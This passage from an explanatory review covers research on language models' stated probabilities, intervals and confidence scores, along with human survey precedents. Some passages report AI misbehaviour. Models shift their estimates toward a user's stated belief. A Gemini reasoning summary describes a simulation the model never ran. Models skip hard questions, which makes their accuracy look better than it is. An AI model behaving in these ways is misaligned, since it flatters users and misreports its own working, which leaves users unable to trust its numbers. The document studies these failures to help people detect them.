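The narrower set was better in three of the six comparisons, so the models' preference for it was no better than chance. ChatGPT gave its highest confidence, 70%, to the worst set in the table. Six comparisons are too few to measure how reliable such percentages are, but nothing here suggests that the confidence field contained useful information. In their wider sets, ChatGPT and Gemini also moved the centres to zero, which discarded directions they had already got right. Claude kept its centres away from zero.

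The problem persists in newer models. In Zou and Liu's tests, the 95% ranges implied by Opus 4.7's priors contained all ten coefficients on diabetes but only four of ten on breast cancer. Flash-Lite's contained nine on diabetes and one on breast cancer. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) also reports low coverage for 95% intervals.

Spreads that are all too narrow could still be useful if they were wider for less accurate guesses. Renda and colleagues found that whether they were depended mainly on the subject. Models' uncertainty matched their errors well on health statistics, but not reliably on jobs or company finances. Models were too confident about company finances and not confident enough about jobs, so widening every spread by the same factor would not fix the problem.

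Renda and colleagues asked o4-mini and GPT-4o for priors using three templates: one for the parameters of a distribution, one for a mean and standard deviation, and one for five percentiles. The choice of template had no consequential effect on accuracy or calibration, and neither did changing the system prompt, the sampling temperature or the amount of reasoning. All three templates included an instruction to reason first, so comparing them can't show whether reasoning helped.

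The parameter version did risk errors of scale, because one of the permitted distributions, the lognormal, takes its centre as a logarithm. The template included a warning that entering 30 to mean 30 dollars would produce a median of about 10 trillion dollars. Renda and colleagues left the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, out of their main analysis because it kept getting the units wrong.

A stronger argument for separating the centre from the spread comes from an experiment by Zou and Liu, who kept the model's centres but replaced its spreads. They set the spread with a standard statistical method that compares the centres with the data. If the two are far apart, the method widens the spread, which gives the centres less influence. They tested it on a simulated problem with random true coefficients, where Opus's centres could be right only by luck. With Opus's own spreads, predictions were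 clearly worse than with a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Setting the spread from the data reduced that harm to about a quarter of its size.

This protection makes predictions slightly worse when the model is right. On the three datasets where the centres were most helpful, the models' own spreads gave predictions 0.5% to 2.5% better than spreads set from the data. The method also needs data to compare the centres with, and the manager in the launch example has none until they find records of past launches.

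## How often do the ranges that models give contain the truth?

A template that requires an interval collects both a central estimate and a spread. Intervals are easier to check than standard deviations or likelihood ratios, because anyone who has the correct answers can count how often the intervals contain them. Researchers who have done this have almost always found that models' ranges, like people's, miss the truth far too often.

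### Does a higher confidence level produce a wider range?

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduces FermiEval, a benchmark built from Science Olympiad questions that students answer to the nearest power of ten. For example, covering Pennsylvania with pennies would take about 10^13 of them. The paper tests three small commercial models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model) on 500 questions from the benchmark's test set. The models gave each range as two whole-number exponents, so 12 and 14 meant 10^12 to 10^14.

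On average, the 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time. The misses were large, since any answer outside the range was at least a full power of ten away. The requested confidence level made little difference to coverage. GPT-4o mini's coverage was 63% for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals. With 500 questions, differences of that size could be due to chance.

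Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model has a sensible distribution of possible answers but uses only a random slice of it each time. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 99% interval drawn from it covers 99% of 65%, or 64%. A 95% interval covers 62% and a 90% interval covers 59%. These predictions are close to GPT-4o mini's results, but the results also fit a simpler explanation, that the model writes a range of about the same width whatever confidence level the prompt specifies.

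Repeating each question would help distinguish between the two explanations. If the slices are random, the ranges should vary between attempts, and Epstein and colleagues prove that combining many attempts could then recover the correct bounds. But the proof assumes that the tunnel exists, and they did not repeat the queries. Zou and Liu's results for priors are discouraging, because Flash-Lite's repeated responses had nearly the same errors.

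GPT-4o mini's token probabilities contained more information about its uncertainty than the ranges it wrote. Epstein and colleagues had it answer with a single exponent, read off the probability of each possible exponent, and collected the most likely ones until their combined probability reached the requested confidence level. Coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels. They also used an interval score, which penalizes ranges for being wide as well as for missing the truth. By this measure, the new ranges were better at the 95% and 99% levels but worse at 90%.

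Later models do respond to the confidence level. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 numerical forecasts based on news stories, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage. Three of the models gave wider ranges when asked for 95% confidence instead of 80%, though not wide enough. Leaving the level out of the prompt lowered the share of GPT-5.4's ranges that contained the truth from 75.3% to 68.2%, so a template should at least state the level. When models had a news search tool, the share of their 90% ranges that contained the truth ran from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

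### Population statistics from memory

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor and colleagues found much lower coverage when they asked eleven models 400 questions about populations. The questions were split equally between a personality survey, two collections of health statistics and job data from Glassdoor. One asked what percentage of people from Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. The models had to give an estimate and a 95% interval. The researchers calculated the answers from raw data, so the exact figures did not appear in published sources.

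The models' ranges contained the truth between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6%, compared with 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The gap was narrower between GPT-5.2, at 20.0%, and its smaller counterpart, at 14.8%.

Many of the estimates were poor, so narrow ranges were only part of the problem. A range centred on a guess that is far too low has to be very wide to contain the truth. Opus's median error was about 23% of the true value, and Haiku's was about 90%. On percentage questions from the US health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. When the true figure was above 50%, the models' estimates beat a constant guess of 50% only 57.8% of the time.

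At low effort, GPT-5-mini gave no usable answer on 33.5% of questions, and Haiku gave none on 25%. Most of the unusable replies were refusals or requests for clarification, which Hobor and colleagues consider appropriate when a model has little confidence. But skipping hard questions can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Gemini 3 Pro's median error was 15.9% at low effort, when it skipped 21.5% of questions, and 20.9% at high effort, when it skipped none. DeepSeek-Reasoner failed to answer 88.8% of questions at low effort because it used up its 2,000-token limit on reasoning.

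### Effort, information and structure

Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit from more reasoning. Higher reasoning effort produced wider ranges, but the share of ranges that contained the truth did not change significantly. Accuracy sometimes improved. For example, GPT-5.2's median error fell from 70.6% at low effort to 39.0% at medium.

Qin and Andriushchenko found somewhat better results in a forecasting test that gave the models background information but no search tool. The table shows how often the models' 90% intervals contained the true value.

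| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | – | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |

Only Opus's gain is clearly too large to be chance. On the population questions, Opus's median error stayed at about 23% regardless of effort. The type of question may explain the difference, since a model can reason from the background information given with a forecasting question but has to rely more on memory for a population statistic.

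Web search had mixed effects too. When Hobor and colleagues let four models search the web for 25 questions from each dataset, the models' estimates got worse more often than they improved. The median error rose by 140% for Sonnet 4.5 and 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. It roughly halved for GPT-5.2, but that could have been chance. They conclude that search disrupts models that are already accurate. Sonnet doesn't fit this explanation well, because its median percentage error on the full set of questions was larger than GPT-5.2's at the same effort. They didn't measure how search affected coverage. In the forecasting test, where the news contained facts that the models could not have learned in training, search generally improved coverage, especially for open-weight models.

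In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues showed 11 models the first fifth of a language model's training run and asked them to predict the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of its later results. Giving the models records of related runs reduced the error of their median forecasts by 39% on one type of curve, but a coding sandbox and literature search helped little.

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Predictive Credit* that adding structured explanations did not improve a model's ranges. They asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to forecast how a change to a machine-learning experiment would affect its results, and to give an 80% interval. Some prompts included a card with up to six fields, such as the expected direction and size of the effect and a result that would prove the explanation wrong. The cards made the intervals 21% wider, but the intervals contained the true result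 49.3% of the time with cards and 51.4% without. Fewer than half of the cards had any content, which may have weakened their effect.

In another set of experiments, the cards reduced the difference between repeated forecasts by 64.5% but barely changed their accuracy. A card written for the same experiment with a different random seed worked nearly as well. Agreement between repeated answers is therefore weak evidence that a template has improved the model's knowledge.

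### Newer models

The newest models still give ranges that are too narrow, even when they calculate the ranges from data. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, invented stories with simulated data. In one story, a subsidy influenced whether farmers irrigated their land, and irrigation increased soil erosion. The models wrote code to estimate effects like this one and calculate 95% intervals. Only 39% of the 2,231 intervals contained the true effect, and for Astra the figure was 46%.

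In 72% of the cases where the interval missed the true effect, the estimate was within 25% of that effect but the interval was too narrow. Half of these intervals would have had to be at least 2.7 times as wide to include the true effect. In most of the other misses, the estimate was further off.

Nearly all the failed analyses that Leban and colleagues traced calculated their intervals with standard formulas or by resampling the data, and successful analyses used much the same methods. These methods measure how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another, but they can miss other sources of error, such as faulty measurements, unless the analyst accounts for them. This probably explains much of the fall in coverage from 79% with clean data to 29% with the most badly distorted measurements. A range can therefore come from a traceable calculation and still be falsely precise.

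*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on a computer strategy game. The models read a report on a paused game and forecast how it would develop. The researchers then replayed the rest of the game 1,000 times to compare each range with a distribution of outcomes instead of a single result. The ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile should have contained 90% of outcomes, but they contained between 22% and 77%.

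Many of these forecasts were too low as well as too narrow. At 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 55.8% of the time, when the rate should have been at most 25%. For historical US measles cases forecast 20 weeks ahead, it was 82.3%. Widening such ranges at both ends would raise coverage, but much of the extra width would be at the low end, where it is less needed. The models ran at their lowest available reasoning settings, so these may not be their best results.

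### Using past misses to widen new ranges

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that corrects a model's ranges by using its past errors. Suppose the manager has records of 39 software launches. The model, without seeing the outcomes, gives an estimate and a 95% interval for how late each launch was. The version used by Hobor and colleagues then works like this:

1. For each past launch, divide the model's error by the width of its interval. If the estimate was 6 weeks, the interval was 4 to 8 weeks and the true delay was 12 weeks, the score is 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5.
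2. Sort the 39 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Add one to the number of launches and multiply by 0.95. The result is 38, so the 38th score becomes the correction factor. Suppose it is 1.5.
4. For a new launch, multiply the width of the model's interval by this factor, and extend the new interval that far on each side of the estimate. If the model gives 5 weeks, with an interval of 3 to 7 weeks, the new interval extends 6 weeks each way, from one week early to 11 weeks late.

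The new interval is three times as wide as the original because the factor of 1.5 applies on both sides. Hobor and colleagues report that factors of 2 to 5 were typical and say these make the intervals 2 to 5 times as wide, but by their formula the intervals become 4 to 10 times as wide.

The method works because, if the new launch is similar to the past ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 38 in 40, or 95%, chance of being in the first 38. This is true no matter how the model came up with its ranges.

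Small samples make the correction unstable. The method needs at least 19 past cases at the 95% level, and with fewer than 39, the largest score alone sets the factor. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 cases, which is too few for the 95% guarantee. They had at most about 30 calibration questions for each combination of model, effort level and dataset, so one bizarre answer could have greatly widened every interval in a group. Coverage still came close to 95% for most combinations.

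Epstein and colleagues used a version that extends both ends of every range by the same amount. It brought the coverage of 99% intervals close to 99% and improved their average interval score by 59%, so the reduction in misses outweighed the extra width.

The guarantee applies to the average over similar questions. If a quarter of launches are troubled, the corrected intervals could contain the true delay for every routine launch but only 80% of troubled ones, and overall coverage would still be 95%. If the manager switches to a different kind of project, the guarantee no longer applies.

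The correction also adds no knowledge about a particular launch. A model that wrote "6 weeks, from 4 to 8" every time could reach 95% coverage if the factor were large enough. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) gives an example in which conformal intervals contained 98 of 100 true values but were so wide that they gave almost no information about whether those values were close to zero.

### Invented, or stated too finely?

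An interval can be too narrow even when the estimate is useful, and an estimate can be poor even when the interval is wide. Suppose a model's estimates are usually within four weeks of the true delay, and it gives 6 weeks with an interval of 5 to 7. That interval is falsely precise, and widening it to 2 to 10 weeks would fix this while keeping a useful estimate. The intervals in *CausalDS* that were well centred but missed the truth are like this. If the model would write 6 weeks for any launch, the estimate itself is confabulated, and a wider interval only makes the error harder to notice. Haiku's population estimates were closer to this case, since their median error of 90% meant they had little value.

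A model can make up the width of a range even when its estimate is good. FermiEval's results suggest that small models do this, because the requested confidence level hardly affected how often their ranges contained the truth. Asking for a number may also hide doubts that a model would express in words. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) found that one model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when answering in words, but in 80% when it had to choose a number on a scale where 5 meant certain. However, that test used a confidence scale, and a range gives a model more room to show doubt.

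Some evidence suggests that models give wider ranges when they know less. Qin and Andriushchenko found that every model they tested tended to give wider ranges when its estimates were further from the truth. But they divided both the width and the error by the true value, which can create this pattern on its own. For example, a model might give a range of 80 to 120 for two quantities whose true values are 100 and 10. The two ranges are equally wide, but relative to the true values, the second is ten times as wide and has a much larger error. In their test of priors, Renda and colleagues found a reliable link between width and error only for health statistics.

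Models may also have information about their uncertainty that does not appear in their answers. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) describes a small predictor that used a model's internal activity to estimate how much the model's answers would vary over repeated attempts, though this variation is not the same as error.

The manager could test whether the model's widths are informative by calibrating two sets of intervals on the same past launches. One set would scale the model's widths, and the other would use the same width for every launch. If the scaled intervals had the same coverage on new launches but were no narrower on average, the model's widths would have added nothing useful.

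## Do a model's numbers agree with each other and with what it does?

To calibrate a model's intervals, the manager needs records of past launches. Without records, they can still check whether the model's numbers are consistent. If the model puts the chance of a late launch at 20% and the chance of an on-time launch at 70%, the manager can tell before the launch that at least one figure is wrong.

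### Does an update match the model's own likelihoods?

Bayes' rule relates the prior, the likelihoods and the posterior, so a researcher can measure each one separately and check whether they are consistent. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* with base models from five families, the largest with about 15 billion parameters. They took the values from token probabilities, not from numbers the models wrote.

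One set of test items compares novelists. For Jane Austen and William Shakespeare, Imran and colleagues measured:

- the prior, from the probability of each name after "My favourite author is"
- the likelihood, from the probability of "social observers" after a text that names the author and continues "I prefer reading"
- the posterior, from the probability of each name after a text that mentions the preference for social observers

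They then compared two quantities:

expected update = log (probability of the evidence given Austen ÷ probability of the evidence given Shakespeare)

observed update = log (odds of Austen against Shakespeare after the evidence) − log (the same odds before it)

A model's actual update equals the expected update if the model follows Bayes' rule exactly. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two, calculated here over 6,460 combinations of a pair, a piece of evidence and a preceding conversation. The table shows a smaller and a larger model from each family. The slope is how far the models moved for each unit of expected update.

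| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.477 → 0.595 | 0.351 → 0.329 |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.00 | 0.505 → 0.681 | 0.340 → 0.396 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.31 | 0.594 → 0.688 | 0.295 → 0.352 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.658 → 0.739 | 0.381 → 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 → 14.77 | 0.667 → 0.743 | 0.390 → 0.482 |

Larger models were more coherent, with one exception among the GPT-2 models. But a correlation doesn't measure whether updates are the right size, so a model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a coefficient of 1. All the models in the table moved less than half as far as their own likelihoods implied. At a slope of 0.48, a likelihood ratio of 4 has the effect of a ratio of about 1.9, and a 20% prior rises to 33% instead of 50%. Imran and colleagues could not fully explain the shortfall. Some of it may come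 from the measurement, because token probabilities depend on wording as well as meaning, and noise in the likelihoods flattens the slope.

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar check on written numbers. It asked chat models to judge how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether a custom was acceptable in a given country. For each case, it collected the fields of a Bayesian template: a prior, the probability of some evidence if the claim was true, the probability of that evidence if the claim was false, and a posterior. It then calculated a posterior from the first three numbers and compared it with the one the model gave.

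The typical gap (the root-mean-square difference) was 20 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45 for Mistral 7B. In the launch example, if a model puts the chance of a resignation at 10% for late launches and 8% for on-time ones, a resignation should raise a 20% prior for a late launch only to 24%. A stated posterior of 50% would be 26 points too high, which is close to the typical gap for Claude Haiku 4.5.

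Atwell and colleagues found that model size made little difference to this gap, which seems to conflict with the earlier result. The choice of measure may explain the conflict. Imran and colleagues discuss an older experiment in which GPT-4 was no more consistent with Bayes' rule than GPT-3.5, and suggest that measures based on the size of errors can penalise models for more confident predictions.

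The wording of the request mattered more than size. Atwell and colleagues also asked models how many times out of ten they would call a claim true. This widened the gap for five of six models, to 42 points for GPT-4o mini and 50 for Haiku, so asking for a frequency doesn't always help. This prompt asked models to predict their own answers, whereas the frequency prompt that may have slightly improved forecasts asked them to think about 100 similar cases.

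### One chat or several

*From Prompts to Posteriors* tests whether models' forecasts obey three basic rules. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. A stricter condition can't be more probable than a looser one. Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. Three models answered ten sets of questions for each rule, either in separate chats or in a single chat where the earlier questions and answers stayed visible.

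Gemini 2.5 Pro gave these answers in separate chats:

| Question | Answer | Related question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? | 35% | Will it not do so? | 88% |
| At the end of October 2026, will Russia hold 70% or more of Donbass? | 60% | 75% or more? | 80% |
| Will an India–Pakistan conflict cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% |

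Someone who used the Taiwan answers as prices for two bets, each paying $1 if it wins, would spend $1.23 and always get back exactly $1. Philosophers call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book.

In separate chats, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the sets. In a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10% of the sets, and Gemma 4 31B in only one of 30.

The rates for separate chats look worse than they are, because any difference counted as a violation, even 50% against 51%. The models also ran with some randomness, so they could have contradicted themselves on identical wording. In one pair, one question asks whether courts will "block" restrictions on postal ballots and the other asks whether they will "strike down" the restrictions. These aren't equivalent, because a court can block restrictions temporarily without striking them down. But neither randomness nor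 loose wording easily explains 35% and 88%.

The single-chat rates, on the other hand, overstate the model's consistency, because it can see its earlier answers. Once 35% is visible in the chat, the model can answer the negative question by subtracting 35 from 100. The questions about stricter and looser conditions ran from loosest to strictest, so the model only had to avoid raising its answer. The paper concludes that a modern reasoning model's numbers within one dialogue generally behave like a proper probability distribution. That is useful if the model has to calculate with them, but it doesn't show that the numbers are justified. If the Taiwan chat had started with the negative question, the model might have answered 88% and then 12%. Both chats would be coherent, but their estimates of the chance of a blockade would differ by 23 points.

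A filled-in template is a single chat in this sense, because the model generates each field after the previous ones. The agreement between 20%, 4 and 50% on the manager's form is therefore hardly any evidence for the 4.

Agreement means more when the model's other answers aren't in the prompt. *From Prompts to Posteriors* also tests this with a game of 20 Questions about animals. Some prompts asked the model to judge how a particular animal would answer each question, such as whether it swims, and others asked how well the animal fitted all the answers so far. The two sets of judgements diverged after a few questions without reasoning, but Gemma 4 31B with reasoning kept them mostly consistent for up to ten. The prompts didn't include the model's earlier judgements, so the agreement probably came from what it had learned about animals. A model has much less information to draw on when the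 question is about one resignation at one company.

### Why repeating the question isn't enough

Asking the same question in many fresh chats prevents the model from seeing its earlier answers, but it is still a weak test. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 factual questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%.

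Asking related questions was more informative than repeating the same one. Xu and colleagues also tested how well models knew facts connected to each answer. Under pressure from other agents, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6% on the questions where it knew the connected facts best and by 28.8% where it knew them worst. The other three models showed the same pattern. The study tested facts rather than probabilities, and changing an answer when several others disagree can be reasonable. Still, the manager would probably learn more by asking in separate chats how many launches are on time, how many are over a month late and how many companies lose a senior engineer than by asking for the same prior 30 times.

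### Do decisions follow the stated probabilities?

Researchers can also check a model's numbers against what it recommends. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients. They asked for the probability of a condition in one chat and, in another, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying babies. The models were Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning.

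We don't know how a model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm, so no single threshold separates sensible decisions from inconsistent ones. Yamin and colleagues therefore looked for patterns that no reasonable set of preferences could produce. Suppose a model gives many patients the same 60% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses it more often in those who turn out to have it than in those who don't. Its decisions must reflect information that the 60% leaves out.

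This pattern appeared in all four models on all four tasks, but the amount of missing information varied widely. Knowing the true outcome made the model's decisions up to 23% easier to predict for DeepSeek R1 on fever, but less than 1% easier for GPT-5 with high reasoning on diabetes. Noise in the probabilities could explain some of the effect. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, the probability it gave typically varied by about ten points, so any single answer is an imprecise measure of whatever drives the decision.

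Models did better on a simpler test, which was whether a model becomes more likely to diagnose a condition as the probability it states for that condition rises. GPT-5 with high reasoning never significantly violated this rule, and the only clear violations in choices between yes and no came from Llama on diabetes. Choices that involved deferring followed the rule less consistently. On fever, for example, DeepSeek R1 had significant violations in 30% of the comparisons between deferring and ruling the condition out.

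Yamin and colleagues also tested whether models' probabilities agreed with each other. A patient's overall chance of heart disease should equal the average of the chances for each age group, weighted by how likely the patient is to be in that group. Models usually missed this equality by more than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities. The models whose decisions best matched their probabilities did not consistently do better on this test. So a model's probabilities can be a fair guide to its recommendations even when they are inconsistent with each other, and the reverse is also possible.

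### A Bayesian instruction without room for working

The same experiment included a prompt that told models to "use proper Bayesian reasoning", starting from how common the condition is in the general population. The models had to reply with only two probabilities. The table gives averages in percentage points. The shift is the typical difference between answers to the Bayesian and standard prompts, and the errors are how far answers typically were from the true probabilities.

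| Model | Variation between repeats | Shift with Bayesian prompt | Error, standard prompt | Error, Bayesian prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11.0 | 13.8 | 22.4 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 8.9 | 14.1 | 22.7 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.1 | 20.3 | 21.9 | 27.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.7 | 26.6 | 34.3 | 27.8 |

The instruction changed every model's numbers more than repeating the question did. It made three models less accurate and improved only Llama, which had started out much worse than the others. In the forecasting experiment, a Bayesian prompt also made forecasts worse.

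A lack of room to reason can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 with high reasoning could reason before they replied, and their accuracy fell the most. The instruction may have been misleading. The heart data came from people who had both an electrocardiogram and a heart ultrasound at a medical centre. Heart disease is likely to be much more common among them than in the general population, so a model that followed the instruction would have started with too low a probability. A prior field has the same weakness if the template doesn't specify which population the prior should describe.

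Yamin and colleagues tested decisions only with the standard prompt, so it's unclear whether the Bayesian numbers matched the models' recommendations any better.

### How much does a user's opinion move the number?

A justified probability should change in response to evidence, and not just because the user hopes for a particular answer. The two influences are hard to separate because a user's opinion can be evidence. The manager, for example, may know something about the software company that they haven't mentioned. To address this, Atwell and colleagues compared three versions of each question: one with no opinion, one in which a named third party believed the outcome would occur, and one in which the user believed it would ("I believe").

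The results are average changes in log odds, which are easier to read as likelihood ratios. If the logarithms are natural, the user's opinion had the same effect as a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.5 for GPT-4o mini and 3.2 for the smallest Llama model. These ratios would raise a probability of 50% to 54%, 60% and 76%, respectively.

Only some of this shift was deference to the user. For GPT-4o mini, a third party's opinion would have raised a 50% estimate to 58%, so presenting the opinion as the user's own added little. The small Llama model barely reacted to a third party's opinion, so almost all of its shift came from the opinion being the user's.

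A template has no separate field for this influence. Suppose the manager mentions expecting a delay, and the model's posterior rises from 50% to 60%. If the template lists only the resignation as evidence, the model can make the arithmetic work by raising the prior to 27% or the likelihood ratio to 6. A reader would then mistake the manager's own opinion for independent support.

A user's opinion can even make a model's numbers look more coherent. When Atwell and colleagues asked for each number five times, adding the user's opinion cut the gap between GPT-4o mini's answers and the Bayesian posterior from 25 points to 16. They describe this as being right for the wrong reason, because the model had often reacted too weakly to the evidence and the opinion happened to push it in the same direction as the evidence.

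### Confidence, difficulty and round numbers

The most common quantitative field is probably a confidence score. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions and had them return their answers and confidence in JSON. On average, the models gave 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were generally overconfident on hard logic problems but underconfident on easy questions about science and reading passages, and people tend to make the same errors.

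Comparisons like this usually mix difficulty with subject matter, so Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, that varies only the difficulty. Each prompt gives a person's sex and minimum age, and the model guesses their age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables provide the true chance that the guess is that close. Guessing a man's age at death to within 20 years is easy if he has already reached 80, while guessing anyone's to within one year is hard. On the one-year questions, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%.

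LifeEval also shows whether confidence responds to difficulty. Michael and colleagues measured how quickly overconfidence grew as questions became harder. A slope near 0 means that confidence fell along with the chance of success, while a slope near 1 means that confidence stayed about the same as that chance fell.

| Model | Average confidence | Average true chance | Slope | Share of round numbers |
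|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.092 | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.1% | 54.5% | 0.180 | 90.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6% | 53.8% | 0.192 | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.604 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.996 | 100% |

Claude Haiku 3 guessed lifespans almost as well as the others, but its confidence hardly varied with difficulty. Its scores are a clear example of confabulated numbers alongside reasonable answers. Subtracting 27 points from every score would correct the average but leave the scores just as uninformative. The models sold as reasoning models did much better, with an average slope of 0.168 against 0.732 for the rest, so confidence fields don't always produce this failure. LifeEval is a favourable case, though, because a model can work out the answer from well-known facts about mortality.

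Whether a score is a round number is a poor guide to whether to trust it. Sonnet 3.7 rounded far more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash but was better calibrated. Rounding a calibrated forecast to the nearest 5% barely makes it less accurate, and Dai and Wang found no loss from using a coarser scale.

Rounding matters more near 0% and 100%. Going from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, and rounding 2% down to 0% rules the event out, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero, whatever the evidence. A template that feeds its numbers into Bayes' rule therefore needs finer steps at the ends of the scale than in the middle.

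### Does the written working produce the number?

Many templates call for a reason or a calculation next to each number. Two examples in *From Prompts to Posteriors* show how much the value of this working can vary. In both, the prompt describes a set of invented proteins, giving the distribution of each protein's properties and the results of some experiments, and the model has to calculate the probability of each protein. The prompt contains every input, so there is a correct answer.

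In the easier example, Gemma 4 31B wrote out how well the measurement fitted each protein, applied Bayes' rule and got 96.7% for the most likely one, which is exactly right. A reader can check every line of the working and see that it leads to this number. With its reasoning switched off, the model had answered 64.3%.

The harder example has no exact formula, so the usual method is to simulate many random cases and count the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation but could not run code. The summary of its reasoning nevertheless describes a plan to draw samples, average them and use the resulting figures. The table compares its answer with two later attempts.

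| Protein | No code | No code, told not to simulate | With code | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Glycorectin | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| Luminase | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| Somatoplexin | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% | 26.1% |

In its first answer, the model described a suitable method but did not carry it out. When told not to simulate, it argued from the direction of each effect. This argument was sensible within its limits, but it led the model to rule out two proteins with a combined probability of 42%. Once the model could run Python, it wrote and ran the simulation it had described, and its answers were within 1.4 points of the correct ones.

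This is one worked example, and Google shows users only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, so the full text might look different. Not all models behave this way either. Gemma identified that it couldn't run code and used a rough approximation instead. But the example shows that a model's description of a method doesn't prove it used that method. The experiment that removed news articles also suggests this, because it found a weak link between written reasoning and forecasts.

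Actual code and its output are much better evidence of where a number came from, but only for the calculation. If the manager's model ran Python to update the 20% prior, the program would correctly multiply the odds by 4, but the model would still have supplied the 4.

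## What happens when people must put numbers on a form?

People invented figures for forms long before language models did. Pollsters have recorded opinions on laws that didn't exist, psychologists have collected thousands of ranges and probabilities, and an English court has ruled on whether a forensic scientist could multiply likelihood ratios for a shoeprint. These cases cover most of the fields in a Bayesian template.

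### Answers that exist because someone asked

In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues had interviewers ask people in the Cincinnati area whether Congress should repeal the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which did not exist. When interviewers didn't offer "don't know" as an option, about a third of respondents gave an opinion. Most volunteered that they didn't know, which a form with required fields would not have let them do. Far fewer people gave an opinion when interviewers first asked whether they had one. The chance to say no worked as an escape value, although most of the open-weight models in *PhantomFill* didn't use the one they were given.

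A probability question can produce the same kind of answer, but it is harder to recognise. In *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000) studied people who write "50" when asked about a risk. Some of them mean "it's fifty-fifty", in the everyday sense of having no idea, rather than a probability of 50%. The researchers call the resulting excess of 50s a "50 blip". The blip was smaller when a question asked what percentage of a population would be affected than when it asked about one person's risk. Children and less numerate adults gave more 50s, as did people judging events they felt little control over.

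In a large set of answers, a spike at 50 with few answers at 40 or 60 is a strong sign that some of the 50s aren't probabilities, although nobody can tell from a single 50 which meaning the writer had in mind. Treating them all as probabilities can badly distort the average. Suppose 70% of respondents think a risk is about 10%, and the other 30% write 50 because they don't know. The average answer is 22%, more than double the estimate of everyone who had an opinion.

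### Ranges that are too narrow

Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked people to estimate quantities such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. Each person gave a low and a high number and was supposed to be, say, 80% sure that the answer lay between the two. The ranges contained the answer much less often than that. Asking for a range produced far more overconfidence than asking people to choose between two possible answers.

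Part of the shortfall comes from inconsistency. If someone's ranges are the right width on average but vary a lot, the narrow ones lose more hits than the wide ones gain. But Soll and Klayman found that the main cause was ranges too narrow for what the person knew, in some cases only 40% as wide as they should have been.

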